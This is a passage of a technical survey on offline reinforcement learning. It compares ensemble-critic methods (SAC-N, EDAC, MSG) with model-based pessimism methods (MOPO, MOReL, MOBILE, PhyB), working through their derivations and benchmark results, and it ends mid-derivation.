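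Hopper has only three motors, so four gradients pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron would give equal variance in every direction. Hundreds of critics aren't needed for geometric reasons alone. Presumably the critics learn similar gradients because they fit the same data and targets, and a very large ensemble helps by including a few whose gradients differ.

### The diversity term

The direct remedy would be to train the critics to maximize $\lambda_{\min}$. Standard algorithms find the smallest eigenvalue by repeated approximation, and backpropagating through all those steps is expensive. EDAC instead maximizes the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total variance. Since this equals $1 - \|\bar g\|^2$, maximizing it means shrinking the average gradient, and expanding the squared length turns that into a penalty on the cosine similarity of each pair. The critics' loss becomes

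$$\left(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y\right)^2 + \frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},$$

evaluated at recorded states and actions. The weight η sets the strength of the term, and η = 0 gives SAC-N back. The sum over pairs equals the squared length of the summed unit gradients minus N, so its cost grows in proportion to N rather than N².

An example with two motors shows the term's effect. Ten critics all value a recorded action at 50, and their gradients have length 1. The table compares three arrangements of the gradients, with angles measured from the first motor's axis. Its last two columns give the lowest of the ten values after raising one motor's torque by one unit, assuming the critics are linear over that step.

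| Gradient directions | Total variance | $\lambda_{\min}$ | Minimum after raising motor 1 | Minimum after raising motor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at +10°, five at −10° | 0.03 | 0 | 50.98 | 49.83 |
| Evenly spaced around the circle | 1 | 0.5 | 49.00 | 49.05 |
| Five at 0°, five at 180° | 1 | 0 | 49.00 | 50.00 |

With aligned gradients, all ten critics predict a gain of 0.98 from raising the first motor's torque, so their spread is zero and the minimum applies no penalty. The average value also rises fastest in this direction, so the actor moves that way. Aligned unit vectors differ mainly at right angles to their average, so the penalty is weakest in the direction the actor moves. Real gradients also differ in length, which leaves some spread in that direction, but alignment still reduces it.

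With evenly spaced gradients, moving in any direction lowers the minimum by about 1, so the actor stays near the recorded action.

Maximizing total variance doesn't necessarily maximize $\lambda_{\min}$. An and colleagues reason that it does, because it spreads the gradients uniformly over the sphere, but the opposed arrangement reaches the same maximum variance with $\lambda_{\min} = 0$. This gap in the argument matters less than it may seem, because when the average gradient is zero and the slopes don't vary along some direction, every critic's slope in that direction is zero, so the actor has no gradient to follow there. The term therefore doesn't guarantee a penalty in every direction, but it does remove the dangerous case in which all critics predict the same gain.

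### Results on locomotion

An and colleagues tested both methods on 18 locomotion datasets, with four training runs of 3 million updates each. SAC-N scored an average of 84.5, EDAC 85.2, and their own run of CQL 73.7. Imitating the recorded actions scored an average of 49.9, and SAC with two critics 16.2.

| Dataset | CQL | SAC-N (critics) | EDAC (critics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
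| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| Hopper, random | 5.3 | 31.3 (500) | 25.3 (50) |
| Hopper, expert | 106.5 | 110.3 (500) | 110.1 (50) |

SAC-N and EDAC improved most over CQL on mediocre data, where a policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour to do well, while expert data left little room for improvement. On Hopper, SAC-N and EDAC both matched the online expert after learning from mediocre data. Extra critics mattered less when the data were varied. On the full replay buffer of a HalfCheetah expert, plain SAC scored 86.8 and SAC-N scored 84.5, and SAC-N needed at most five critics to do well on any of the replay datasets.

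Two further results support the explanation. An and colleagues gave CQL up to 100 critics to test whether it needed only a larger ensemble. Its score on Hopper's medium dataset fell from 61.9 to 43.7, and adding the diversity term to CQL raised the score to only 69.2. They also measured the squared distance between each policy's actions and the recorded ones, using 500,000 samples from each medium dataset, and found that SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL. SAC-N and EDAC therefore chose actions outside the data, and their returns show that this helped. But neither result shows that the critics predicted the value of those actions accurately.

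The weight η has a large effect on Hopper. The scores below are for EDAC with 50 critics.

| Hopper data | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |

Without the diversity term, 50 critics failed on the medium data, where 500 had scored 100.3. By the formula, the penalty is about 2.25 standard deviations with 50 critics and 3.03 with 500, a small difference compared with the jump in score. The penalty seems to have to pass some threshold before it can stop values from diverging through bootstrapping. On the random data, any amount of diversity hurt performance, and the reported EDAC result uses η = 0, which makes it SAC-N with 50 critics. An and colleagues acknowledge that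 a larger η can make the policy more conservative, which is undesirable when the recorded behaviour is poor.

An independent rerun partly confirms the scores. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, reimplemented ten offline methods and tested them on nine of the locomotion datasets. EDAC came first with an average of 92.9, almost exactly its original average on those datasets. SAC-N averaged 83.5, about nine points below its original result. Most of the shortfall came from Hopper's medium data, where its final policy scored 40.8 instead of 100.3. The results table of the CORL code library also lists the best score reached during training, which was 101.8 for SAC-N on that dataset, so it had found an excellent policy before its performance fell. The final score is the fairer one because someone training offline can't test each saved policy in the environment to pick the best.

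*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) reused the rerun's locomotion scores in a comparison of nine methods, and EDAC still had the highest average. The paper's own method, which adjusts its pessimism from state to state, scored 85.2.

### Weak results on the robotic hand and in mazes

An and colleagues tested both methods on eight Adroit hand datasets of human demonstrations and imitations of them. EDAC did well at twirling a pen, scoring 52.1 on the human data and 68.2 on the imitation data, against 35.2 and 27.2 for their run of CQL. SAC-N scored only 9.5 on the human pen data, which they partly attribute to the dataset having only 5,000 transitions. EDAC scored about 10 on opening a door, and neither method scored above 1 on hammering or moving a ball. These results also took much more tuning. The diversity weight was between 10 and 1,000, compared with 0 to 5 for locomotion, and they stopped training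 after 200,000 updates because CQL's performance declined after that.

The rerun by Tarasov and colleagues gave worse results. On the human pen data, EDAC peaked at 35.8 during training but finished at 5.1. Over twelve Adroit datasets, EDAC averaged 18.8 and SAC-N 12.4, while plain imitation averaged 48.2. Even with expert demonstrations of the pen task, EDAC scored −1.6 and imitation 109.7. This is a serious failure, because a method that keeps its policy where its critics are reliable should at least be able to copy an expert.

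Both methods also scored 0 on all six AntMaze datasets. Sparse rewards may be part of the reason. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is discounted to about 0.05, and the disagreement penalty, which adds up along the route, can easily exceed that. Mazes aren't a problem in themselves, since SAC-N had the best average of all ten methods in Maze2D, where a point-like agent has to reach a goal in a flat maze.

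### Computing cost

An and colleagues timed the methods on Hopper's medium data, which needed the most critics. A thousand updates took 21.4 seconds with SAC, 30.8 with EDAC, 38.2 with CQL and 44.1 with SAC-N at 500 critics. SAC-N used 5.1 GB of graphics memory and EDAC 1.8 GB. The critics can run in parallel, so using 500 of them only about doubled SAC's running time. At these speeds, 3 million updates take about 26 hours with EDAC and 37 with SAC-N.

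EDAC's updates take less computation than SAC-N's, but they don't always make training faster. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) measured how long each method took to reach its published score in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*. EDAC took about as long as SAC-N because it needed more updates. SAC-N's median time was under two hours on their faster hardware, but some datasets took up to nine. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) still lists long training and the many critics needed on Hopper as drawbacks of EDAC.

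### What the added spread measures

The spread of SAC-N's critics is naturally interpreted as uncertainty, since nothing in their loss rewards disagreement. EDAC's critics disagree partly because their loss includes a diversity term that rewards it. This term has the same weight, η, at every recorded action, no matter how many other recorded actions are nearby, so the spread could reflect the choice of η more than any lack of data.

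The term is also in tension with the original argument. An and colleagues objected to penalizing every unfamiliar action, yet the stated purpose of diversification is to make the variance large in every direction away from the data. In the evenly spaced case above, the average slope is zero and the minimum is highest at the recorded action. A policy trained on such an ensemble would stay there even if the recorded action were mediocre and the data clearly showed a better one nearby.

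The best evidence for diversifying the critics' gradients with respect to the action, as EDAC does, comes from a comparison on Walker2d's expert data. The alternative tested was a training term that favors differences between the critics' values at recorded actions. With a small weight on this term, the values grew until they overflowed. With a large weight, the critics disagreed nearly as much on recorded actions (a spread of 10.6) as on random ones (15.1), and the policy's raw return was 368. EDAC's spread was 1.2 on recorded actions and 10.5 on random ones, and its return was 5,236. EDAC's critics can still agree on the recorded actions because it diversifies their gradients and not their values.

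Suppose again that a state has recorded torques of 0.2 and 0.4. Every critic has to fit both values, so the diversity term cannot push their slopes between the two far apart without increasing the squared error. Outside that range, it can push the slopes apart without increasing the error. The spread of EDAC's critics then measures how far they can differ while still fitting the data, which is a reasonable definition of ignorance. In continuous control the same state almost never occurs twice, so this argument depends on the networks generalizing across similar states. It also depends on targets that are themselves estimates.

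*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that critics trained on separate parts of a dataset are too similar in practice and so underestimate uncertainty, which justifies adding some diversity. Deciding how much to add is harder. An and colleagues tuned η separately for different datasets, and nothing in the procedure compares the critics' spread with the size of their errors. The final spread therefore gives a penalty of useful strength, but a spread of 10 does not necessarily mean an error of about 10.

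The critics' spread also depends on training time. Nikulin and colleagues tracked it during long runs and found that it levelled off for recorded actions but kept growing for random ones. The ratio of the spread on random actions to the spread on recorded ones grew much faster when they increased the batch size from 256 to 10,000 and raised the learning rate. With the same number of critics and the usual batch size, SAC-N reached a similar ratio much later, in runs of 10 million updates. The dataset was the same throughout, so uncertainty due to limited data shouldn't have changed. On the medium HalfCheetah data, scores at the usual batch size began to rise only once the penalty had reached a certain level and the policy had moved close enough to the recorded actions. This is at least as consistent with the spread acting as a general pull toward the data as with it showing where the critics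 are wrong.

*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) designs the spread more explicitly. It directly maximizes the standard deviation of the critics' values for out-of-distribution actions, on the principle that uncertainty should be higher for those actions. A penalty built this way will separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, but it has no obvious way to spare an unfamiliar action whose value is easy to predict. Sparing such actions was the reason for penalizing uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity.

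Taking the minimum separately for each action discards information, even when the critics' spread measures ignorance perfectly. Suppose one critic gives actions A and B values of 10 and 6, and another gives them 6 and 10. The minimum is 6 for both actions, but either critic gives a value of 8 to a policy that picks each action half the time. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) prove in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SAC-N's minimum is equivalent to preparing for the worst case in a box of possible values, where every action can have its lowest value at the same time. They replace the box with shapes that account for how the values of different actions vary together. With only 1,000 recorded transitions from LunarLander, a simple landing game, SAC-N scored 69, and an ellipsoid fitted to the ensemble's values scored 97. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 98 and 104. These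 experiments used finite lists of actions, so they don't measure how much the box would reduce performance on a robot with continuous torques.

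## MOPO and MOReL: penalizing disagreement between learned models of the environment

Unlike a critic, which trains on value estimates, a dynamics model trains on recorded next states, so its error can be defined without value estimates. This allows the strongest formal argument for penalizing uncertainty. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, so a policy with a high penalized return must also do well in the real environment.

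Two concurrent papers developed this argument. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a graded penalty from the reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and ends the simulated episode when the policy reaches an unknown one. Both methods train the policy on rollouts, sequences of steps generated by running the policy in the learned model. Rollouts can reach states that are not in the dataset, so the penalty has to cover unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

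### From prediction error to lost return

Let $T$ be the real dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned ones. A policy $\pi$ has expected discounted return $\eta(\pi)$ in the real environment and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ in the model, and the environment and model use the same reward function. Let $W_j$ be the expected discounted return from running $\pi$ in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. Then $W_0 = \eta(\pi)$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$ as $j$ grows.

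$W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in whether the real environment or the model produces one particular transition. Their difference is therefore

$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\left[G(s_j,a_j)\right], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the return that π would collect in the real environment from $s'$ on. Adding up all the differences cancels the intermediate terms:

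$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\left[G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This equation is exact. A wrong prediction matters only if the predicted next state has a different value from the real one. The average is over states and actions visited in the model, which a computer can simulate. But $G$ depends on the real dynamics and the true value function, which are both unknown.

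Yu and colleagues therefore bound $G$ by a distance between the two predictions, $|G(s,a)| \le c\, d(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a))$. The distance $d$ can be the total variation distance, defined here as the largest difference between the two predictions in the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. This choice requires only that rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, and gives $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Alternatively, $d$ can be the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the predicted states are. This requires the value function to change no faster than some fixed rate between neighbouring states.

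A function $u(s,a)$ is an admissible error estimator if $d(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)) \le u(s,a)$ for every state and action. With such an estimator and $\lambda = \gamma c$, the penalized reward is $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$. The penalized return $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ is the return π collects in the model under this reward, and it satisfies

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\left[r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

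### The guarantee for the learned policy

MOPO looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along π's rollouts in the model. For any other policy π,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized return. The factor of 2 appears because the penalty is subtracted once from π's return under the model, and that return may already be too low by the same amount.

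The learned policy is therefore at least nearly as good as every policy with a small $\epsilon_u$. These policies should include the one that collected the data, since the model was trained on its behaviour. They also include any better policy that departs from the data only where the model remains accurate.

An admissible estimator is useful only if it is also small where the model is accurate. Setting $u$ to the largest possible distance everywhere satisfies the definition, but in a task without early endings, this subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the policy that exploits the model most still ranks highest.

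The constants are also large. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the total variation version gives λ = 99. An error estimate of 0.01, on a scale that goes up to 2, then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, which is almost the maximum reward.

### MOReL's halt state

MOReL starts with a detector that labels a state-action pair "known" if the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ is guaranteed to be at most α. It labels every other pair "unknown", even if the model happens to be accurate there. The detector and the model define a pessimistic decision process:

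- From a known pair, the next state comes from the learned model and the reward is the ordinary one.
- From an unknown pair, the process moves to an extra state called HALT.
- HALT has no exit, and every step there gives a reward of −κ.

A planning algorithm then searches for the best policy in this process. The theory sets κ to $R_{\max}$, the largest reward in absolute value, so that HALT is at least as bad as any outcome in the real environment. Any policy's value in the pessimistic process then exceeds its real value by at most the sum of two terms, one for model error on known pairs and one for errors in the starting distribution.

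If the planner is perfect and the starting distribution is known, the policy that MOReL returns falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right],$$

where τ is the time at which $\pi^*$ first takes an unknown action in the real environment. With γ = 0.99 and $R_{\max} = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100. If the optimal policy first meets an unknown pair after 300 steps, the second term is about 10. If it does so after 10 steps, the term is 181 and the guarantee is nearly empty. The first term grows quickly as well, since α = 0.001 already contributes about 40.

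Kidambi and colleagues also show that no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind. They construct a chain of states with a reward at the far end and a dataset that leaves out most of the chain, so the data don't show which actions lead through the missing states. For small gaps in coverage, the loss of a policy learned from this dataset matches MOReL's bound up to a logarithmic factor as the dataset grows.

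### The same choice under both penalties

Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, with γ = 0.99. Route A gives a reward of 1 per step and has an error estimate of 0.02 throughout. Route B starts with one step that has no reward and an error estimate of 5, then gives 1.2 per step with an estimate of 0.02. Route C gives 1.5 per step with an estimate of 0.9 throughout. MOPO uses λ = 1. MOReL classifies a state-action pair as unknown if its estimate exceeds 1, and uses κ = 1.5.

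| Route | Return in the model | MOPO's penalized return | MOReL's pessimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar throughout | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| B: one risky step | 118.8 | 111.8 | −148.5 |
| C: moderate risk throughout | 150.0 | 60.0 | 150.0 |

MOPO selects B because the robot is penalized once for the risky step and then returns to familiar ground. Yu and colleagues give this as an advantage of a graded penalty. MOReL rejects B and selects C, where the estimate stays just under the threshold and so incurs no penalty. In MOReL's theory, this is acceptable only if α is small enough that errors on known state-action pairs have little effect, even over a long route.

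The best route depends on what the estimates mean. If the risky step in route B is where the robot falls over, MOPO chooses the worst route. The settings matter as much as the form of the penalty. MOPO switches to route A with λ = 5, and MOReL switches to it with a threshold of 0.5.

### What the programs compute

Neither program has an admissible estimator or a guaranteed detector. MOPO trains seven neural networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\Sigma_i$. The penalty is

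$$u(s,a) = \max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts, combined over all dimensions of the state. This is not disagreement. Five networks could predict five different next states with great confidence and receive almost no penalty. They could also agree perfectly and receive a large one if each expects noise. Yu and colleagues write that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat λ as a setting to tune. On most datasets they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 with rollouts of one or five steps, and reported the combination with the best final score.

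MOReL's program does measure disagreement. It trains four networks and computes

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|_2,$$

the largest distance between any two predicted next states. A pair is unknown if this exceeds a threshold, which Kidambi and colleagues set to the average disagreement on the dataset plus a tuned multiple of its standard deviation. They set such choices by running policies in the real environment. As with critics, the networks may share a mistake, and the detector would then label the pair known.

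Even if these quantities correlated strongly with the model's error, the guarantee would still not apply, because the theorems need an upper bound on that error at every state and action. The total variation versions also have a problem on D4RL's locomotion tasks, where the simulators are deterministic. A normal distribution gives zero probability to any single point, so its total variation distance from a deterministic outcome is always the maximum, however accurate its mean. Every state-action pair would then be unknown under MOReL's formal definition for any useful α.

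The Wasserstein distance avoids this, but it assumes that the value function changes gradually, which Yu and colleagues say is generally impossible to verify in their setting. On Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so two nearly identical states can have very different values.

MOPO's policy training also departs from its theory. The theorem concerns complete rollouts, but in practice MOPO stops its rollouts after one or five steps on D4RL and uses SAC's critics to estimate the rest of the return. The theorem doesn't cover errors in those critics, and an exact dynamics model wouldn't remove them.

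### The 2020 results

On twelve D4RL datasets, MOPO averaged a score of 36.7. MBPO, the same kind of algorithm without a penalty, averaged 23.5, and offline SAC averaged 4.1. MOPO did best on varied data, scoring 67.5 on Hopper's medium-replay dataset. It did poorly on the narrower medium datasets, scoring 17.8 on Walker2d's.

MOPO's result on Hopper's medium-expert data is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation 111.9. A policy that imitates the data should have a small $\epsilon_u$, so by the theorem MOPO should score nearly as well as that policy. Either the penalty was large even on familiar behaviour, or it failed to bound the model's error, or training didn't find the best policy under the penalty.

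Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that require behavior outside the recorded data. In one, the recordings show HalfCheetah running, but the task also rewards jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 1,070 for the best model-free method. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at a 30-degree angle after training on data recorded while it learned to run straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded episode at 2,312. At 60 degrees its return fell to 841, less than half that of the best recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

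The MOPO paper reports an ablation that changed only the penalty. One version penalized the true prediction error, obtained from the simulator.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between models | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
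| True prediction error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

A penalty was essential on the two tasks that require leaving the data, but made no difference to the average return on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data. Using the true error as the penalty raised the return by 9% on the medium-replay data but did slightly worse than MOPO's own estimate on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues take the small gaps as a sign that their estimator works well. Returns alone can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, in which the policy needs some penalty that grows with distance from the data but the penalty's accuracy matters much less.

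Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL, against 54.9 for conservative Q-learning and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL also had the best score on 12 of 20 other datasets from four simulated robots. The D4RL gap doesn't show that a threshold is better than a graded penalty, because MOReL also uses a different planning algorithm and much longer rollouts. Its lead over MOPO came entirely from Hopper and Walker2d. MOPO scored higher on all four datasets for HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early when the robot falls.

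They also varied the threshold on Hopper, expressing it as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset. In this test, exceeding the threshold ended the episode but added no negative reward.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic process | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

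With thresholds up to 1, the pessimistic return was below the true return, as the theory predicts. With a looser threshold or none, it was above the true return and the policy was worse. A suitable threshold can therefore produce a real lower bound, at least for the final policies on this task, but identifying one required knowing the true returns.

Newer comparisons are less favourable to MOReL. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists an average score of 65.1 for MOReL over 18 D4RL datasets, against 73.7 for conservative Q-learning. On HalfCheetah's expert data, MOReL scored only 8.4. Kidambi and colleagues had proved that, with enough data, MOReL's policy is at least nearly as good as the policy that collected the data, but that result clearly doesn't hold for the practical version.

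### When pessimism is provably near-optimal

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a more general argument that doesn't require a separate dynamics model. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. At each step $h$, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and clips the result to between 0 and the highest return still possible.

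The penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the error in that estimate is at most $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ at every state, action and step at once. When this holds, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The average covers only the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the real environment, so uncertainty elsewhere does not matter, including uncertainty caused by poor data coverage of bad actions.

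A one-step example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while 99 other actions have a true average of 0 and appear once each. All rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 single observations is about 2.5 on average, so choosing the action with the highest estimate almost always picks one of the worse actions. Subtracting $3/\sqrt{n}$ from each estimate, where $n$ is the number of observations, lowers the good action's estimate by only 0.3 and the others by 3. Choosing the highest estimate then picks a worse action only about 1% of the time.

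The general theorem assumes that a valid penalty is available. Jin and colleagues prove that one exists when the transitions and rewards are linear in a known set of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\text{data}} \phi\phi^\top.$$

This penalty is large for feature combinations that are rare in the data. No offline algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee in this setting, apart from factors that depend on $d$ and $H$. The data must come from the same environment but needn't cover all of it. If the data don't cover the optimal policy's path, the bound still holds but is too large to be informative. The theorem doesn't provide a valid penalty for neural networks that learn their own features, nor does it show that disagreement is one.

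A valid penalty also doesn't guarantee good performance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high, so an unnecessarily large penalty can reduce performance. For environments with finitely many states, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a simple penalty of about $H/\sqrt{n}$ with one that replaces $H$ with the standard deviation of the outcome. Both are valid, but the simple one is overly pessimistic. If $H$ is 100 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the simple penalty is about 20 times as large as the other.

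MOPO's penalty also lacks the $\sqrt{n}$ in the second formula. Predicted noise belongs in that formula because noise makes an average harder to estimate, but the resulting error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. MOPO penalizes the predicted noise itself, which treats aleatoric uncertainty as if it were epistemic, so in a random environment its penalty would remain large even with unlimited data.

### How the penalty has changed since

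Researchers from both teams soon tried to do without uncertainty estimates. In *COMBO* (2021), Yu, Kumar and colleagues called such estimates difficult and unreliable for deep networks, and instead extended conservative Q-learning to state-action pairs from model rollouts. Kim and Oh proposed another alternative in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism* (2023), which bases the penalty on how often similar state-action pairs occur in the data, using short codes to group them. This penalty is closer to those in the proofs, although the grouping determines which pairs count as similar.

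MOBILE keeps the ensemble but measures disagreement about value instead of the next state. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the critic's target separately with each dynamics model and penalize the spread of the results. In outline, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - \beta\,\mathrm{Std}_i\left(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T_i,\,a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right).$$

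MOBILE's penalty is close to zero when the models disagree about a joint angle that has no effect on future rewards, but large when they disagree slightly about whether the robot is about to fall. This brings the penalty back to the quantity $G$ in MOPO's derivation, which measures a model's error only by its effect on value. Sun and colleagues call MOPO's penalty a loose bound on the error in the critic's target and report that their own is significantly closer to that error. MOBILE also beat earlier methods on most D4RL tasks. But its penalty still misses errors that all the models share, and it can be too small if the critic overestimates the value of a fall.

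MOBILE estimates the spread by sampling next states. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a practical number of samples approximates the target's mean and variance poorly. The paper proposes calculating how the uncertainty propagates through the critic instead of sampling.

For each state and action, PhyB, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, draws ten dynamics models from a larger pool and keeps the five that predict the lowest value for the next state. It averages these five values with weights proportional to $\exp(-q_i/\lambda)$, so lower values $q_i$ get higher weights, and it has no separate penalty term. PhyB averaged 91.0 on the 18 D4RL datasets, with the same settings for all. Replacing the weighted average with a single one of the five models lowered the score on Hopper's medium data from 109.4 to 97.6.

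PhyB also has a lower-bound theorem, which applies in full only if the true dynamics are among the sampled models. Even an accurate model can differ from the true dynamics, though Lin and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy in practice because networks can predict accurately. When the condition holds, the theorem still allows the estimate to exceed the true return by up to $\lambda\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$, where $k$ is the number of models kept, or about 53 units of return for their default settings and γ = 0.99. More pessimism didn't always help. Drawing only five models and keeping all of them scored higher than the default on all three medium-expert datasets.

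A simulated currency sale, where the exchange rate fluctuates at random, tests the kind of randomness that D4RL leaves out. PhyB scored 101.6 and MOPO 64.7, as expected if MOPO penalizes aleatoric uncertainty. But TD3+BC, a model-free method that adds an imitation term to the actor's objective, scored 100.4, so avoiding MOPO's problem didn't require a better uncertainty estimate.

*VIPO*, presented at ICML in 2026, also addresses the problem that heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. It adds a loss for inconsistency between value estimates to the dynamics model's training, so that training takes into account which prediction errors affect the return.

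## MSG: the view that disagreement is meaningful only between independently trained critics

The dynamics models in MOPO and MOReL each learn from recorded next states, so no model's predictions affect another's training. The critics in REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC, however, all train toward one target that the ensemble computes. In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum argue that this is a serious mistake. A shared target removes the disagreement that critics should build up about later steps, and subtracting the spread can then raise a value instead of lowering it. Their method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), gives each critic its own target.

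Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor, and the dataset contains nothing about the middle section. The return from the entrance depends on what happens in the middle, so critics that disagree about the middle should also disagree at the entrance. With separate targets they do, because each critic's estimate for the middle feeds into its own estimates for earlier positions. If the critics share a target, they all learn the same value for the step before the gap, lowered by the penalty in the target, and they agree from there back to the entrance.

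### The two procedures side by side

Both procedures evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$ by repeated regression on the dataset. Let $m$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the critics' values at a state and action, and let $a' = \pi(s')$.

| Step | Independent targets | Shared targets |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the target for critic $i$ | $y_i = r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$ | $y = r + \gamma\left[m(s',a') - \sigma(s',a')\right]$ |
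| Fit the critic | $Q_i(s,a)$ toward $y_i$ | $Q_i(s,a)$ toward $y$ |
| After the last round, report | $m(s,a) - \sigma(s,a)$ | $m(s,a) - \sigma(s,a)$ |

REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC use a minimum in place of the mean minus the spread, but they share the target in the same way.

### What Theorem 3.1 states

The theorem covers infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has an exact formula. The values that matter are those at the "next pairs", meaning each recorded next state together with the policy's action there. If critic $i$ fits a list of targets $Y_i$, its predictions at the next pairs are

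$$Q_i = C\,Y_i + e_i.$$

Each row of the matrix $C$ contains the weights on the recorded transitions' targets in one prediction. These weights are the same for every critic. The term $e_i$ is the part of critic $i$'s random starting function that remains after fitting the data. It averages to zero over critics, and it is the only source of disagreement other than the targets.

Independent targets are $Y_i = R + \gamma Q_i$, where $R$ lists the recorded rewards. Substituting this into the formula again and again gives $Q_i = B(CR + e_i)$, with $B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$ The sum settles down only if $C$ is small enough, and Ghasemipour and colleagues assume that it is. After many rounds, the two lower confidence bounds are

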